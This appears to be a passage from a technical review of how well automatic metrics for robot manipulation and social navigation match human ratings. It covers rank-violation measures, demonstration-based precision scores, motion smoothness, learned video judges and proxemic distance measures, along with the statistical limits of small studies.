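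A metric can also agree with people on most rollouts and still rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose people accept 82 of policy A's 100 rollouts and 80 of policy B's. If a metric wrongly rejects five of A's good rollouts and makes no other mistakes, it agrees with people 97.5% of the time but ranks B first.

The RBench result of 0.96 also measures agreement between averages, here for ten video generators. It doesn't show how often RBench would give the higher score to the video a person prefers when two generators respond to the same prompt.

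### DeepMind's scripted tasks

An early test of scripted metrics against people suggests that they can be better at detecting bad agents than at ranking good ones. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, studied agents that followed instructions and answered questions in a simulated house called the Playhouse. In the reference evaluation, people gave the agents instructions in real time and judged the results. The team compared these judgments with three cheaper measures:

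| Measure | Who or what judges | Spearman correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | a program | 0.46 |
| Scripted probe tasks | hand-written success rules | 0.64 |
| Continuations of recorded scenarios | people watching video | 0.81 |

The first measure gives every action equal weight, so predicting that a person will do nothing counts as much as predicting a grasp. The probe tasks are closer to the scripted metrics of robot benchmarks, and success is just as hard to define for them. To score "lift", for example, a programmer has to decide how high is high enough and whether the height should depend on the object. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), an earlier study of agents in a simulated playroom, found that people's sense of when they had finished a task didn't always match the programmed rule.

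The Interactive Agents Team found that the automatic measures helped identify very bad agents but were too noisy to trust for agents above a certain level. A correlation across all agents can hide this problem, much as failures can inflate a correlation across rollouts. The third measure did best, but it still relied on people to judge success, so its result of 0.81 isn't evidence that a program can replace them.

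The live scores used as the reference were also flawed, because people tended to give easier instructions to less competent agents, which presumably made those agents look better. A metric based on the same tasks for every agent could disagree with the live scores for that reason alone.

Agreement can also break down once agents train on the metric. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that agents trained on the scripted rewards did well on the probe tasks but struggled with people. Choosing agents by their probe scores would have favored these agents.

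### Mean maximum rank violation

Reversing two nearly identical policies matters less than reversing a good one and a bad one. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to take this into account. They wanted to know whether SIMPLER, their set of simulated tasks, ranked policies as real robots did. They objected that Pearson's correlation penalizes a simulator for not following a straight line even if it gets the order right, and that it can change a great deal with small amounts of noise when the policies perform similarly. With $R_i$ as the reference score of policy $i$, $M_i$ as the metric's score and $N$ as the number of policies, their measure is

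$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(M_i<M_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the metric gets the order of $i$ and $j$ wrong, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real gap among the wrongly ordered pairs, then averages these gaps across policies. A perfect order gives 0.

In the RBench comparison, the human scores of the three reversed pairs differed by 0.002, 0.027 and 0.087. Each gap counts twice, once for each model in the pair, so MMRV is 2 × (0.002 + 0.027 + 0.087)/10, or 0.023. The reversal of CogVideoX-5B and LTX-Video accounts for three quarters of this total, while the near-tie between DreamGen and LongCat-Video contributes almost nothing.

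HF-WM's MMRV was 0.002. Its only violation was a predicted tie between two policies whose real success counts differed by one session out of 90, and (1/90)/6 is about 0.002. HF-WM didn't reverse any pair, although its Kendall's tau-b was 0.929 rather than 1. That value results when 13 of the 15 pairs are in the right order, one pair ties only in reality and one ties only in the prediction.

MMRV has a weakness too, because adding policies that are easy to rank lowers it without correcting the metric's mistakes. If the metric reverses two policies whose real scores differ by 30 points and orders all the others correctly, MMRV is 0.20 with three policies but only 0.06 with ten. Viola shows how to undo this effect. If the metric gives one of $N$ policies a unique top score, that policy's real score is at most $N$ × MMRV/2 below the best one. This limit is 30 points in both cases.

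An MMRV calculated separately for each task can also be perfect when the metric chooses the wrong policy overall:

| | Task 1: people | Task 1: metric | Task 2: people | Task 2: metric | Average: people | Average: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90 | 65 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 42.5 |
| Policy B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 65 |

The metric correctly ranks A higher on the first task and B higher on the second, so its MMRV is 0 on both. But it overestimates B's advantage on the second task, which gives B the higher average, although people give A the higher average. The loss can be much larger than these 10 points. For the published results of WorldGym, another learned simulator, Viola calculates that using a metric with a perfect MMRV could still lead to choosing a policy 52 points worse than the best. Anyone using a score to choose a single policy therefore needs each policy's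 average as well as the MMRV.

### How much six policies can show

A high correlation is weaker evidence when it comes from only a few policies. A random ranking of three policies has a one in six chance of matching the human order exactly. With six policies, the chance is one in 720, so HF-WM's result is very unlikely to be luck. Its correlation of 0.983 is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 0.998 under the usual formula.

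That formula assumes the six policies are a random sample, but researchers usually test whatever policies are available. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found a strong correlation across eight variants of the same policy. A new policy that moves differently might cause errors that none of those variants caused.

Viola bounds how bad a choice of policy could be given only the published agreement figure. With 15 or more policies, a metric can have a correlation of 0.9 and still lead to the worst possible choice. For HF-WM's six policies, a correlation of 0.983 limits the loss only to about 32 points, whereas the MMRV limits it to about one point. These are worst cases, and a metric with ordinary random errors would usually do much better.

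The one-point limit also relies on the measured success rates being exact. With 90 sessions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so the true order of policies that appear to differ by a point or two may be the reverse. Viola reanalyzed four real-robot experiments, allowing each policy's true rate on each task to fall anywhere within its 95% confidence interval. Even a perfect metric could not guarantee choosing a policy within five points of the best in any of the four.

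Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by resampling the sessions many times and recalculating the agreement each time. They should keep all the policies' results from the same session together, since a difficult scene may affect every policy. To generalize to new policies, they also have to resample the policies. With only six policies, the interval will usually be wide.

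## Manipulation: success, motion and precision measures compared with ratings

Most tests that compare manipulation metrics with human judgment are about execution quality, which is how well a robot does a task by general standards such as precision, smoothness and speed. Preference satisfaction depends instead on what a particular user asked for. A robot that smoothly lifts a mug by its body has executed the task well, even if the user wanted it to use the handle. The tests are still evidence about preference scores, because they show whether a program can tell better rollouts from worse ones when all of them finished the task.

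### How SPECTRA scores a rollout

Genua and colleagues designed SPECTRA to infer from examples how much precision a task requires, without hand-written rules. For each task, a script produces 30 successful demonstrations in a simulator. The script changes where the objects start and how the robot carries them through open space, but keeps critical steps such as grasping and insertion the same. SPECTRA treats whatever stays constant across the demonstrations as required and whatever varies as optional.

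The demonstrations run at different speeds, so SPECTRA aligns them by progress instead of by time. A vision-language model lists the stages of the task, such as approach, grasp, reach and release, and simple rules about object positions determine where each stage starts. SPECTRA then divides each stage into ten equal steps. At each step it records relative poses, the position and orientation of one object measured from another, such as the peg from the box or the gripper from the peg.

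A relative pose can vary in six independent directions, three for position and three for rotation. To compare rotations with changes in position, SPECTRA converts rotations into the distance they move points on the object's surface. It then finds the combinations of movement and rotation along which the demonstrations vary most and least. If the standard deviation along one of these directions is below 4 mm, that direction counts as a constraint. For example, the sideways position of a peg entering a hole is a constraint, but the rotation of a cube on a flat target is not.

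To score a new rollout, SPECTRA divides each deviation along a constraint by the standard deviation in the demonstrations, or by 3 mm if that is larger. The tolerance is the 95th percentile of these values in the demonstrations themselves, and only the excess over the tolerance costs anything. Averaging the excess over constraints and then over time gives the cost $c$, and the score is

$$Q = g\,e^{-c/2}$$

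where $g$ is 1 if the objects end up where the task's success check requires and 0 if they don't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the peg's sideways position has a standard deviation of 3.5 mm and the tolerance is two standard deviations, or 7 mm. A peg that is 10.5 mm off is three standard deviations out, so the excess is 1. If the robot satisfies three other constraints, the cost at that moment is 1/4. If the error lasts for half of the rollout, $c$ is 0.125 and $Q$ is 0.94.

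Because $Q$ is averaged over time, a short error lowers it very little, however bad the error is. If the peg were ten standard deviations beyond the tolerance for 2% of the rollout, $Q$ would be 0.98, although someone watching might remember mainly that error. $Q$ also has no term for speed, so a robot that slams a mug down along the correct path gets the same score as one that follows the path gently.

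Genua and colleagues first checked that $Q$ detects what it should by taking well-planned rollouts and making the robot tilt or roll the object (or, for the drawer, the gripper) by up to 45 degrees along the way. The average score fell as the angle increased in all seven tasks. At 45 degrees, it dropped from 0.99 to 0.56 for peg insertion, but only to 0.92 for placing a sphere, whose orientation doesn't matter.

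### The comparison with raters

To find out whether people care about the same errors, Genua and colleagues compared $Q$ with the average scores that 15 raters gave to 81 successful and 24 failed rollouts. The rollouts came from three learned policies (Diffusion Policy, ACT and π0.5), and the raters didn't know which policy had produced each one.

They tested four other measures in the same way. One is a learned progress score from *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026). A model estimates from the video how much of the task is complete at each moment, and the score combines how directly this estimate rises, how far it falls back and how often it stalls. Another is the vision-language judge Qwen3-VL-32B, which received the same task description and quality criteria as the raters.

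The remaining two, path length and jerk, are common scripted metrics. If $x_t$ is the position of the robot's hand at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps and $\Delta t$ is the time between them, *RoboEval* defines them as

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert$$

$$J = \frac{1}{(T-3)\,(\Delta t)^3}\sum_{t=4}^{T}\lVert x_t-3x_{t-1}+3x_{t-2}-x_{t-3}\rVert$$

Path length, $L$, is the total distance the hand travels. Jerk, $J$, is the rate at which its acceleration changes. A hand that is at 0, 1, 2 and 3 cm at 0.1-second intervals has zero jerk, because the third difference of its positions, 3 − 3(2) + 3(1) − 0, is 0. If its positions are 0, 1, 3 and 3 cm instead, it covers the same distance but stops suddenly, and its jerk has a magnitude of 30 m/s³.

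Over all 105 rollouts, the Spearman correlation with the average rating was 0.81 for $Q$, 0.50 for the learned progress score and 0.28 for Qwen3-VL. As with other pooled figures, failures account for much of the correlation. A score that identified every failure but ordered the successes randomly could reach about 0.53, and the learned progress score and Qwen3-VL both fell below that. A score that identified every failure and matched $Q$'s correlation of 0.61 among the successes would reach almost exactly $Q$'s overall 0.81.

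The table gives the correlations for successful rollouts alone. A positive number under "shorter path" or "lower jerk" means people rated shorter or smoother motions higher.

| Task | Successes | $Q$ | Learned progress | Qwen3-VL | Shorter path | Lower jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 14 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Place a can | 14 | 0.65 | 0.01 | – | 0.39 | 0.45 |
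| Place a sphere | 12 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Poke a cube | 12 | 0.64 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Stack cubes | 12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Plug in a charger | 8 | 0.87 | −0.38 | −0.62 | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| Insert a peg | 9 | 0.44 | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.55 |
| All together | 81 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Qwen3-VL has no figure for the can because it gave every can rollout the same score. Genua and colleagues suggest that the small misalignments that separate good successes from bad ones are hard to see on video. $Q$ has a considerable advantage because it uses exact object positions from the simulator.

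The bottom row understates how much better $Q$ did than path length. The correlations for the seven individual tasks average 0.57 for $Q$, close to its pooled figure, but only 0.20 for path length and 0.30 for jerk. Differences between tasks therefore seem to account for much of path length's pooled 0.42, perhaps because robots do less well on tasks that need longer movements.

### When shorter and smoother is worse

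In peg insertion, people tended to rate shorter and smoother motions lower. They most liked the rollouts that lined the peg up precisely with the hole. A robot may have to slow down and correct its position to do this, which adds distance and jerk. In one of the lower-scoring successes, the robot missed the hole and pushed the peg against the box before inserting it. An error like that can still leave the path short and the motion smooth.

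For closing a drawer, which requires much less precision, jerk predicted the ratings better than $Q$ did. Every ACT rollout was smoother than every Diffusion Policy rollout, and Genua and colleagues conclude that raters told the two policies apart by smoothness. That is plausible, but anything else that distinguished the policies would have produced a similar correlation.

Both results come from very few rollouts. With nine rollouts, a correlation of −0.55 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.2, so we can't be sure that people prefer rougher peg insertions. It is safer to conclude that smoothness can't be used as a measure of quality on every task.

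A larger study by Valle and colleagues, *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, supports this. It compared several motion measures with the high, medium or low grades that engineers gave 908 successful simulated rollouts. The table shows the correlations between lower jerk and higher grades for three policies. It omits OpenVLA's results on two tasks, on each of which OpenVLA succeeded fewer than ten times.

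| Task | OpenVLA | π0 | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Move one object near another | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Put one object in another | – | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Put one object on another | – | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Smoothness was a fairly good guide to quality when the robot only had to pick something up, but its usefulness on the other tasks depended heavily on the policy. The engineers' grading instructions rewarded smooth motion. For example, a high grade for picking up required the robot to move directly to the object "without hesitation or dropping". So jerk agrees with the grades partly because it detects what the engineers had been told to look for.

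Jerk also did not reflect problems with the object itself. In the "move near" task, the engineers gave low grades to some rollouts because the object ended up in the wrong orientation, which would matter for an open bottle of water. Without these rollouts, the correlation for π0 rose from 0.36 to 0.48. Some failed rollouts also scored well on the motion measures because the robot never moved, which gives a perfect jerk score.

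Another measure tracked whether the robot's hand kept getting closer to its target. It distinguished successes from failures better than any other measure in the study. But it did not reliably indicate how well the robot succeeded, since its correlation with the grades of successful rollouts ranged from −0.39 to 0.54, excluding the two tasks on which OpenVLA rarely succeeded.

### Whose standard SPECTRA applies

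SPECTRA's raters received written quality criteria, so they were partly applying someone else's standard. The more those criteria stressed alignment, the less the raters' agreement with $Q$ shows about what people would have noticed or minded on their own. The drawer results suggest that the raters responded to more than geometry, but they were still judging how well the robot did a task that none of them needed done.

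$Q$ measures resemblance to the demonstrations. Genua and colleagues acknowledge that it would penalize a valid strategy that the script never used. Their tests on a physical arm show a mild version of this problem. Carefully planned rollouts scored 0.95 for stacking cubes and 0.93 for placing a can, compared with 0.99 in simulation, mainly because the robot gripped the objects a few millimeters off-center, whereas the script had centered its grip to within 0.2 mm. Users would probably not object to this difference.

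They also scored 360 demonstrations that people performed by remotely controlling the arm. All had passed a visual inspection, but 13 received a $Q$ of 0 because the cube or can was too far from its required position. Genua and colleagues see this as evidence that SPECTRA catches errors that people overlook. They may well be right in a factory, but these are 13 false rejections if the aim is to match the judgment of someone who wanted a can put on a tray.

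Learning from demonstrations could, however, make it easier to score an individual's preferences. Genua and colleagues point out that if every demonstration placed the can with its label facing the user, the label's direction would become a constraint. Similarly, if every demonstration lifted a mug by its handle, gripping the body would lower $Q$. The ratings don't test this use, but researchers could do so by making one set of demonstrations for Ana, who wants her mug next to her laptop, and another for Ben, who wants his far away. Each version of $Q$ should then predict its own user's ratings better than the other user's.

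SPECTRA might still learn too much from the examples. If the grip height on the handle were the same in all of Ana's demonstrations, SPECTRA would treat that height as a requirement, even if she didn't care about it. The demonstrations have to vary in every respect the user considers unimportant, and somebody has to know which those are.

### RoboEval's disagreement between metrics

*RoboEval* compares six policies on eight simulated tasks that need two arms, such as lifting a tray or packing a box. It reports success rate and 13 other measures, including completion time, path length, jerk, collisions and dropped objects. The policy with the highest success rate was also the best in only 34 of the 104 combinations of task and measure.

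In box packing, for example, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of rollouts and ACT in 48%, a difference well within the margin of error. But ACT's average jerk was 6.8 m/s³ and its hands traveled 1.7 meters, compared with 27.6 m/s³ and 4.6 meters for π0.5.

These results show that the measures diverge, but not which of them people would agree with. *RoboEval* tests whether its measures separate policies, whether they stay informative when the task varies and how they relate to success, but it doesn't compare them with human ratings. If each of the 13 measures had been a random number, the most successful of six policies would still have come first in about 17 of the 104 combinations. A measure that overlaps little with the success rate could therefore capture something valuable that success misses, or nothing anyone cares about.

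The human demonstrations in *RoboEval* are a reason for caution about jerk in particular. ACT moved with less jerk than the people controlling the robot on all eight tasks, but it had the highest success rate on only one. *RoboEval* attributes such results to the way policies generate smooth actions and to the small corrections people make, not to better control. The policies' averages also include failed rollouts, while the human figures come only from successes, so a robot that barely moves before failing can lower its policy's average jerk.

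The engineers' grades in Valle and colleagues' study are better evidence that success rates miss differences in quality that people notice. In 500 attempts to pick up an object, π0 and SpatialVLA had fairly similar numbers of successes (161 and 191), but the engineers graded only 51 of π0's as high quality, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's. When the task was to put one object in another, π0 succeeded 72 times and SpatialVLA 42 times, but π0 had only one more high-quality success.

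### Eval-Actions and its expert grades

*Eval-Actions*, first published by Liu and colleagues in January 2026, extends this kind of comparison to real robots, with more than 13,000 recorded rollouts of over 150 tasks. Ten experts graded a subset of more than 6,000 rollouts, 37% of which were failures. Their 10-point rubric covered task completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. The experts didn't know which policy had produced a rollout, or whether a person had been controlling the robot.

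Liu and colleagues then tested how closely several simpler scores matched the average grade on held-out rollouts:

| Score | Spearman correlation with expert grades |
|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.53 |
| Physical measures with weights set by hand | 0.78 |
| The same measures with weights fitted to expert rankings | 0.90 |
| One expert compared with the other nine | 0.91 |

The physical measures describe smoothness, collisions, time and completion, the four things the experts had to consider. The high correlations therefore show that a program can measure what the rubric lists and combine it much as experts do, but not that the rubric lists everything a user would care about.

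The fitted score is also further from perfect than the last two rows suggest. The average of ten experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.99, so a perfect metric could correlate with it at about 0.99.

Hand-set weights are less dependable than the 0.78 correlation implies. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tested a hand-weighted rule based on similar measures, and it correlated with the fitted score at only 0.36. If the first hand-weighted score correlates with the expert grades at 0.78 and the fitted score does so at 0.90, those two scores must correlate with each other at 0.43 or more on the same rollouts. The two hand-weighted scores must therefore differ in some way, and small choices about how to compute or combine the measures may matter a great deal.

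Some of these measures, such as collisions, aren't directly available from a new video, so Liu and colleagues trained AutoEval, a vision-language model that receives images from the rollout and a short summary of how the robot's joints moved. One version predicts the grade and whether the task succeeded, and another also writes an explanation. The first version's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the expert grades, and 0.71 on 50 rollouts with both unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar robot arms.

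Training on grades seems to matter more than AutoEval's particular design. AutoEval's correlation was 0.81, but the same underlying model reached 0.78 after ordinary training on the grades, and another model of similar size reached 0.80. One general model that hadn't trained on the grades had a correlation of 0.01. AutoEval's figure covers failures as well as successes, so it is comparable to SPECTRA's 0.81 over all rollouts, not its 0.61 among successes. But the two studies used different rollouts and criteria, so the equal figures don't mean that the metrics are equally good.

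This AutoEval shares its name with an earlier system, described in *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), that tests policies on real robots around the clock. The earlier system runs a policy, uses a trained model to decide from an image whether the task succeeded, and has the robot put the objects back for the next attempt. Its success rates closely matched those from evaluations run by people, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.942 and a mean maximum rank violation of 0.015. But it records only success or failure. Its 0.942 concerns which policies succeed more often, while the newer AutoEval's 0.81 concerns how well individual rollouts went.

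Liu and colleagues also used their AutoEval to compare five policies, each with 20 rollouts on each of five tasks.

| Policy | Success rate | Rank by success | Average predicted grade | Rank by predicted grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 72% | 1 | 6.23 | 1 |
| π0 | 68% | 2 | 4.47 | 2 |
| RDT | 56% | 3 | 2.43 | 4 |
| Diffusion Policy | 42% | 4 | 2.12 | 5 |
| ACT | 40% | 5 | 3.70 | 3 |

ACT has the lowest success rate but ranks third by predicted grade, ahead of RDT and Diffusion Policy. Its predicted grade is 1.27 points higher than RDT's, a large lead given that RDT succeeded in 16 more rollouts out of 100. Liu and colleagues infer that some policies succeed clumsily, with repeated attempts or unstable contact.

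No expert graded these rollouts, so the change of order could also come from errors in AutoEval. RDT's figures look especially odd. Even if AutoEval gave every failure the lowest grade of 1, RDT's 56 successes would average only about 3.6, which is near the boundary between the rubric's low and moderate bands. Either RDT was very clumsy even when it succeeded, or AutoEval underrated it. Experts could find out which by grading those 56 rollouts.

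## Navigation around people: distance, speed and collision measures compared with ratings

A robot that carries a mug across a room also has to get past the people in it. They may want it to keep its distance, slow down or hurry up, but they usually have not told it which. Research on this problem, called social navigation, has produced many scripted metrics. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, recommended 19 of them but found no convincing way to show that any metric is better than another. They suggested collecting computed scores and human ratings for many runs and calculating how well the two correlate, and two later studies did much the same.

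### What the measures record

Personal-space intrusion is the share of a run that the robot spends closer to someone than a set limit. The limits usually come from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into intimate, personal, social and public zones. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a real robot, sets the boundaries between the zones at 0.45, 1.2 and 3.6 meters.

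Papers use different limits for how close a robot can come to a person before it counts as intruding. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) uses 0.45 meters, *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses 0.5, and *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) uses 1.2. If a robot spends one second of a ten-second run 0.48 meters from someone, four seconds between 0.5 and 1.2 meters away, and the rest farther off, it intrudes for 0%, 10% or 50% of the run, depending on the limit. The papers that use 0.5 and 1.2 meters both report "space compliance", but one measures the time spent outside the limit and the other the time spent inside it, so a high figure is good in one paper and bad in the other.

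Minimum distance is the closest the robot came to anyone. It doesn't reflect how long the robot stayed that close, and it depends on the person as well as the robot. If people step aside, a robot that never gives way can get the same figure as one that does. Collision counts also depend on how people behave. Francis and colleagues describe robots that had a good record around their developers, probably because the developers had learned to keep clear, but then bumped into visitors.

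Time to collision is how long it would take the robot and a person to touch if both kept going in a straight line at their current speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \min\{\,t \ge 0 : \lVert p + t\,v\rVert \le r\,\}$$

Here $p$ is the person's position relative to the robot, $v$ is their relative velocity, and $r$ is the distance between their centers when they touch. If a robot moves at 0.6 m/s toward someone 2 meters away who is walking toward it at 1 m/s, the time to collision is 1.25 seconds. A robot that trails half a meter behind someone at the same speed would never collide with them, so this measure does not penalize it, even though the person might dislike being followed that closely.

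Path efficiency is the straight-line distance to the goal divided by the distance traveled, so a robot that takes a 6-meter route around a conversation to a goal 5 meters away gets 0.83. Cumulative heading change is the sum of the sizes of all the robot's turns, in radians. A robot that turns smoothly 90 degrees one way and 90 degrees back gets the same total as one that makes eighteen jerky 10-degree turns.

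Social work is a measure based on the social force model, which treats people as if forces pushed them away from one another and from obstacles. It adds up the sizes of the forces on the robot and of those the robot exerts on people nearby over the run. A slow run can accumulate more social work just because it lasts longer, so researchers often divide the total by time.

Researchers also have to decide which runs to include. The paper on proxemics-based rewards calculates its social measures only for runs in which the robot reached its goal, because it reports collisions and timeouts separately. RESONATE includes every run. If only successful runs are included, a policy that reaches its goal only when the room is nearly empty could have excellent distance figures.

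### An early check on route-following

Some preferences concern the route itself, such as a request to go behind the sofa. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, introduced a score for how closely a robot follows a reference route, and they compared it with human judgments in the same paper. Dynamic time warping (DTW) pairs up the points of two paths in order, using every point at least once, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. The normalized score is

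$$\text{nDTW}(R,Q) = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\,d_{th}}\right)$$

where $R$ is the reference route, $Q$ is the robot's path, $|R|$ is the number of points in the route, and $d_{th}$ is how close to the goal counts as success. If the route has three points, the robot stays exactly 1 meter to one side of it, and $d_{th}$ is 3 meters, DTW is 3 and the score is exp(−3/9), or 0.72.

Nine raters saw sets of five paths drawn on a grid, each next to the same reference route. They imagined telling a robot to take that route and ranked the five paths in order of preference. For each set, Ilharco and colleagues checked whether nDTW or a rival measure correlated better with the ranking. Compared with the robot's final distance from the goal, nDTW correlated better in 254 sets and worse in 9. This was a weak test, because the final distance doesn't depend on the rest of the route. Compared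 with an earlier measure that depends on the whole route but not on the order of its points, nDTW correlated better in 162 sets and worse in 46, with 57 ties.

These counts show that nDTW was usually the better of two measures, but not how well it matched the rankings. The raters also judged lines on a grid with no people in it. In a real corridor, a robot loses points for briefly leaving its route to let someone pass. Researchers still use the score, for example in *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (2026).

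### Eleven measures and four survey scales

Measures of behavior around people have had fewer such checks. Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, recorded a wheeled robot in a laboratory, with three runs in each of eight scenarios. In some scenarios the robot passed a person in a corridor or crossed the paths of several people, and in one a curious person kept getting in its way. The researchers adjusted the robot's controllers so that it would behave more considerately in some runs than in others.

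Seventy people in Italy, Spain and France then watched top-down animations of the 24 runs and rated the robot from 1 to 5 on four scales: unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and "avoidance foresight" (how well it adjusted its path in advance). The eleven measures were time to goal, path length, heading change, average speed, minimum distance, social work in total and per second, and the share of time spent in each of Hall's four zones.

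Minimum distance and time in the zones correlated with ratings of unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight. Average speed correlated only with foresight. Smoothness correlated with time to goal but, surprisingly, not with heading change. The social work measure did not correlate strongly with any of the four rating scales.

The results for distance are the most convincing because they recur across three scales, although the scales are probably not independent, since people who find a robot friendly are likely to find it unobtrusive too. The evidence for a link between smoothness and time to goal is weaker because Trepella and colleagues tested 44 combinations of measure and scale, and about two would pass a 5% significance test by chance. None of the eleven measures records acceleration or jerk, so it is too early to conclude that a scripted metric cannot capture smoothness.

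The social-work measure may have failed because it includes forces from walls, which can be considerable in a corridor 2 meters wide, and viewers may not care how close the robot is to a wall. RESONATE and *Navigating the Crowd* (2026) still use the measure. The latter tests a controller that itself models people with social forces, so a good social-work score might mainly show that the controller behaves as designed.

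Two features of the study affect the comparison in opposite directions. First, viewers watched top-down animations rather than sharing a room with the robot. The animations make distances very easy to see, which may have encouraged people to judge by distance. Second, Trepella and colleagues rescaled each measure within its scenario, so the best of the three runs always got 1, even if people disliked all three. They only divided the human ratings by 5, so those ratings would stay low. Comparing runs only with others from the same scenario would avoid this problem.

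People who encounter robots in person also seem to respond to more than distance. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* surveyed pedestrians and found that minimum distance was not the only aspect of motion that affected their comfort, or the most important one. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites experiments in which people wanted faster robots to pass farther away. A distance that is acceptable for a robot moving at walking pace may therefore be too small for a faster one.

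### The best of 2,047 subsets

Trepella and colleagues also tested whether the measures, taken together, would sort the runs into the same groups as the ratings. They used k-means clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of groups with similar values. They ran it once on the human ratings and once on the measures, and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{M - E}$$

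$S$ is the number of pairs of runs that share a group in both groupings, and $E$ is the number expected by chance. $M$ is the average of the two groupings' total numbers of pairs that share a group. The index is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for groupings that match no better than chance.

Suppose both groupings divide the 24 runs into two groups of 12. Each grouping puts 132 of the 276 possible pairs of runs together, so $E$ is 132 × 132/276, or about 63. If the groupings disagree about four runs, two from each group, $S$ is 92 and the index is (92 − 63)/(132 − 63), or 0.42.

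With all eleven measures, the index was −0.04, so their grouping of the runs matched people's no better than chance. Trepella and colleagues then tried all 2,047 possible subsets of the measures. The best subset consisted of average speed, minimum distance, time in the intimate and personal zones, and social work per second. It reached 0.54, which means that about three of the 24 runs were grouped differently from how people grouped them, if the groups were of similar size.

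Some of this improvement could be due to chance, because 2,047 subsets were tried on only 24 runs. If each subset sorted the runs by coin toss, a single subset would have about a 1 in 3,600 chance of disagreeing with people on three runs or fewer, and the chance that at least one of 2,047 independent subsets would do so is about 43%. The real subsets share measures, so their groupings are not independent and the true chance is probably lower. Still, 0.54 probably overstates how well these five measures would do on new runs. Social work per second also appears in three of the four best subsets, which is a little suspicious given how poorly social work matched the ratings on its own.

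The researchers' other ranking is less likely to be distorted by one subset that scored well by chance. They added up each measure's index over all the subsets that included it, and the top five were time in the intimate zone, minimum distance, time in the personal zone, average speed and time to goal. This ranking agrees fairly well with the individual correlations, but it comes from the same 24 runs.

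A better test would choose the subset using seven scenarios and try it on the eighth, repeating this until each scenario has been left out once. The subset could also be tested on RESONATE, which has similar measures and scenarios and 320 runs rated by 30 people who were in the room. RESONATE uses the same model of robot at the same top speed, so success there would show that the subset works on new runs, but not that it works in a busy hospital.

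### How much anyone can tell from the motion

Motion alone may not reveal what a person thought of a robot, so some disagreement between measures and ratings may be unavoidable. Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues investigated this in virtual reality in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (2023; journal version 2025). Sixty people followed a robot through a simulated warehouse to a destination they did not know in advance. The robot alternated between guiding them properly and either spinning on the spot or heading the wrong way. The simulation paused regularly for them to rate the robot's competence, how surprising it was and how clear its intentions were, each from 1 to 5.

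A hundred other people then tried to predict these ratings from eight-second recordings. The recordings showed an animation of the follower's face, a moving plot of the robot and its surroundings, or both. The table shows how well these people predicted the competence ratings, and how well a random forest (a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees) did.

| Information | People: exact rating | People: average error | Model: exact rating | Model: average error |
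|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 19% | 1.74 | 33% | 1.43 |
| Motion | 40% | 1.03 | 52% | 0.88 |
| Both | 42% | 0.99 | 52% | 0.82 |

Random guesses were exactly right about 21% of the time and off by about 1.75 points on average, so people learned almost nothing about competence from the face alone. The motion plot was much more useful, which is encouraging for scripted metrics because they use the same kind of information. But an average error of nearly a point on a five-point scale is large when the robot's mistakes are as obvious as spinning in place. Telling apart two policies that both navigate sensibly should be harder.

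The plot also showed the destination, so a viewer could see that the robot was going the wrong way before the follower could know. A metric with access to the goal can also detect the error early, so it may penalize a mistake that the user never noticed.

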